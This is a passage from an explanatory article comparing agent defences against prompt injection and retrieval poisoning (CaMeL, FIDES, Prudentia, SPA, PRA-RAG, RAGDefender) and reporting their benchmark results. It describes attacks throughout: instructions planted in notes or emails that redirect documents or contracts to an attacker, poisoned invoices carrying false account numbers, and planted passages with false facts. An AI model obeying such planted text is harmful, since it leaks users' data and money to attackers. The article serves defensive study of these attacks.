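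Researchers at Google DeepMind found another gap, and Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes. An instruction planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, so the document goes to the wrong person even though the plan hasn't changed.

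The researchers' system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values came from which others. Tags on each value record its source and who may read it, so an address taken from the notes carries the notes' tags. If the recipient isn't trusted, the interpreter can ask the user before sending anything. But someone has to write and maintain the policies behind these checks, and the researchers acknowledge that users may tire of approving exceptions.

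CaMeL's planner can't change its plan after reading a document. FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the agent do so, but with a tradeoff. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES labels each field of a tool's result. The software replaces a field with a variable name only if showing the field would taint the context. The agent might therefore see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body.

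The agent can pass the hidden text to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also inspect the text itself, but this taints its context and restricts its later actions.

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user wants a calendar entry if any of her last three emails contains a meeting request. The agent fetches the emails, and the quarantined model returns only yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the date and participants into a variable, and the agent passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

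A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker at most one bit of influence over the plan. A policy can allow that risk and still block unrestricted text. The attacker could still make the quarantined model give the wrong answer or invent a meeting, so the design protects the agent's choice of tools better than it protects the calendar entry.

The same approach would work for Tuesday's task. The quarantined model could sort the messages into urgent and not urgent, and the agent could forward the urgent ones without reading them. The instruction to send the contract would then reach only the quarantined model, which has no tools.

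FIDES separates asking for a text from reading it. It hides the results of tool calls, but the same technique could work for automatic retrieval. On Monday, the software could insert the handbook passages in full but replace the planted email with a variable name. The model could then decline to read text it had never asked for, and the routes would differ much less.

### What hiding the text costs

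Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and a set of prompt injections. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injected goals. FIDES carried out 21, because it could still inspect hostile text and then act. With the checks, neither agent carried out any.

The checks also stopped legitimate work. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

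| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Office work** | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| **Travel** | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| **Banking** | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| **Slack messaging** | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovered some of the lost work in three of the four areas. It didn't help with travel, where the policy already allowed many tools to run in a tainted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

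Many of the banking failures were refusals that the policy was designed to produce. In these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file taints the context before the agent can make the payment. Even a better model couldn't complete these tasks without the user's approval or a change in the policy.

### Planning around the restrictions

FIDES doesn't show its agent in advance which actions the policy will block. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a version called Prudentia that does, by giving the agent the label of its context and the policy for each tool. Before inspecting hidden text, the agent is supposed to explain why it needs to and list the actions it plans to take afterwards.

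The agent can also ask the user to endorse a text. If the user does, the software treats the text as trusted. When a harmless email lists ten jobs that each need a restricted tool, the user can endorse the email once instead of giving ten approvals.

The February paper measures how much work an agent can finish without interrupting anyone. It compares four designs on AgentDojo, assuming that the user reviews requests properly. The ordinary agent has no labels, so it asks before every consequential action. These are the results with GPT-5:

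| Design | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agent** | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| **Labels and checks only** | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| **FIDES** | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| **Prudentia** | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Labels alone reduced approvals by about a fifth without reducing the number of completed tasks. Prudentia reduced approvals by 86%, but the benefit depended on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, compared with 50.3% for FIDES.

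Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Hostile text diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The tasks favoured this design because the agent only had to comment on a post or upvote it, and could do either without reading the hidden text.

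With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost between 3.9 and 6.3 cents with Prudentia, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents with labels and checks only. Endorsement also makes a careless click more dangerous, because if the employee endorsed the planted email, the assistant could send the contract without asking her again.

Prudentia reduces approvals mainly by leaving text unread or reading it later. An assistant whose software inserts ten full passages before the model starts planning can't do either. This is a good reason for a policy to consider the route when deciding how and when to show the model untrusted text, even if the trust label depends only on origin.

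### When stored text returns

A system also has to preserve the label when it saves text for later. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) considers an agent that stores an invoice one day and pays it the next. If the invoice contains an attacker's account number, the danger appears only on the second day, when the agent pays.

SPA's planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs, and it never sees a tool's output. When the agent stores a result, the software keeps the value, its label and a description separately. Later planners see only the description, which states what kind of data the agent stored, why the agent produced it and which request the agent was handling. An earlier planner wrote the parts that give the data's meaning and purpose, so the invoice's author can't plant instructions in them directly.

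To use the invoice, the new plan must include a step that retrieves it, and the retrieved value keeps its original label. The software checks the whole plan before running it and rejects it if it would send an untrusted account number to a payment tool that requires trusted data.

On AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, SPA without label checks limited attacks to four successes in 949 runs, or 0.4%. The checks stopped those four but cut task completion without an attack from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang then split each task into several requests, so that later steps depended on stored results. There, the checks lowered the attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.2% and task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

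On these figures alone, the checks are not worthwhile, because the fixed plan had already stopped almost every attack. But the attacks in this benchmark mostly try to give the agent new instructions, and a fixed plan does not protect against a false account number. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test provides little evidence about attacks stored in memory for later. The attack success rate was only 0.6% even when later planners could read the stored values and no label checks ran.

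A rule based on the route can block useful work. Someone who asks an assistant to pay an invoice wants an account number from outside the company to reach the payment tool. Girrens and Wang suggest setting separate requirements for each input, or raising a value's trust level after an explicit check. For the invoice, the software could compare the account number with the company's own records.

### Defences that need several passages

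A quarantined model can repeat the false hotel limit as easily as any other model, so hiding text from the planner doesn't solve knowledge poisoning. Some defences against poisoning compare retrieved passages with one another, so they can't help when the model opens a single file.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes K retrieved passages and forms every possible group of n. It represents each group by joining the embeddings of its passages, then finds the smallest region that contains more than half of the groups. It uses the group at the centre of that region as evidence for the answer. If most groups contain no planted text, the centre should lie among the genuine passages.

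Suppose an attacker planted ε of the K passages, and let C(K, n) be the number of ways to choose n items from K. Clean groups form a majority when

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

Ten passages can form 120 groups of three. One planted passage leaves 84 groups clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 56, so the condition fails. With groups of two, the condition would still hold with two planted passages, because 28 of the 45 groups would be clean. However, Tan and colleagues found that larger groups reduced the maximum effect of planted text when the condition held.

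The method also requires a clean majority (2n < K), so it needs at least three passages. Even then, the guarantee assumes that groups with planted text have noticeably different embeddings from clean ones, which an attacker could try to prevent by imitating the genuine passages.

In the main tests, the attacker planted one of eight passages. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, PRA-RAG reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 1% and raised the share of correct answers under attack from 26% to 62%. Zou and colleagues' attack would break the majority condition, because almost all of the five retrieved passages were planted.

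RAGDefender, from Kim, Lee and Koo's *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025), exploits the opposite weakness. An attacker who plants several passages for one question tends to repeat the same claim and key words. RAGDefender removes passages that are unusually similar to one another before the model reads anything. It can therefore work even when planted passages outnumber genuine ones, as long as at least one genuine passage is present.

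RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate against Gemini from 89% to 2% on Natural Questions when planted passages outnumbered genuine ones by four to one. It took about 0.8 seconds per question and needed no extra calls to a language model. It was less effective with a retrieval design called BlendedRAG, where the average attack success rate fell only from 90% to 62%.

A single planted email might escape RAGDefender because it has no near copy. The closest pair of passages could then be two genuine handbook pages, and RAGDefender might remove one of those instead. PRA-RAG is better suited to one planted passage and RAGDefender to several, but an operator usually won't know how many an attacker has planted.

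Neither defence depends on whether the software or the model started the search. If the model searches the mailbox and gets ten passages back, the software can compare them in the same way. The defences don't work for a single named file, whether the model opens it or the software loads it automatically. The assistant would instead have to find a second source that the same person couldn't have written. For example, if the planted email were the only text in the context, the assistant could check the email's $500 limit against the handbook.
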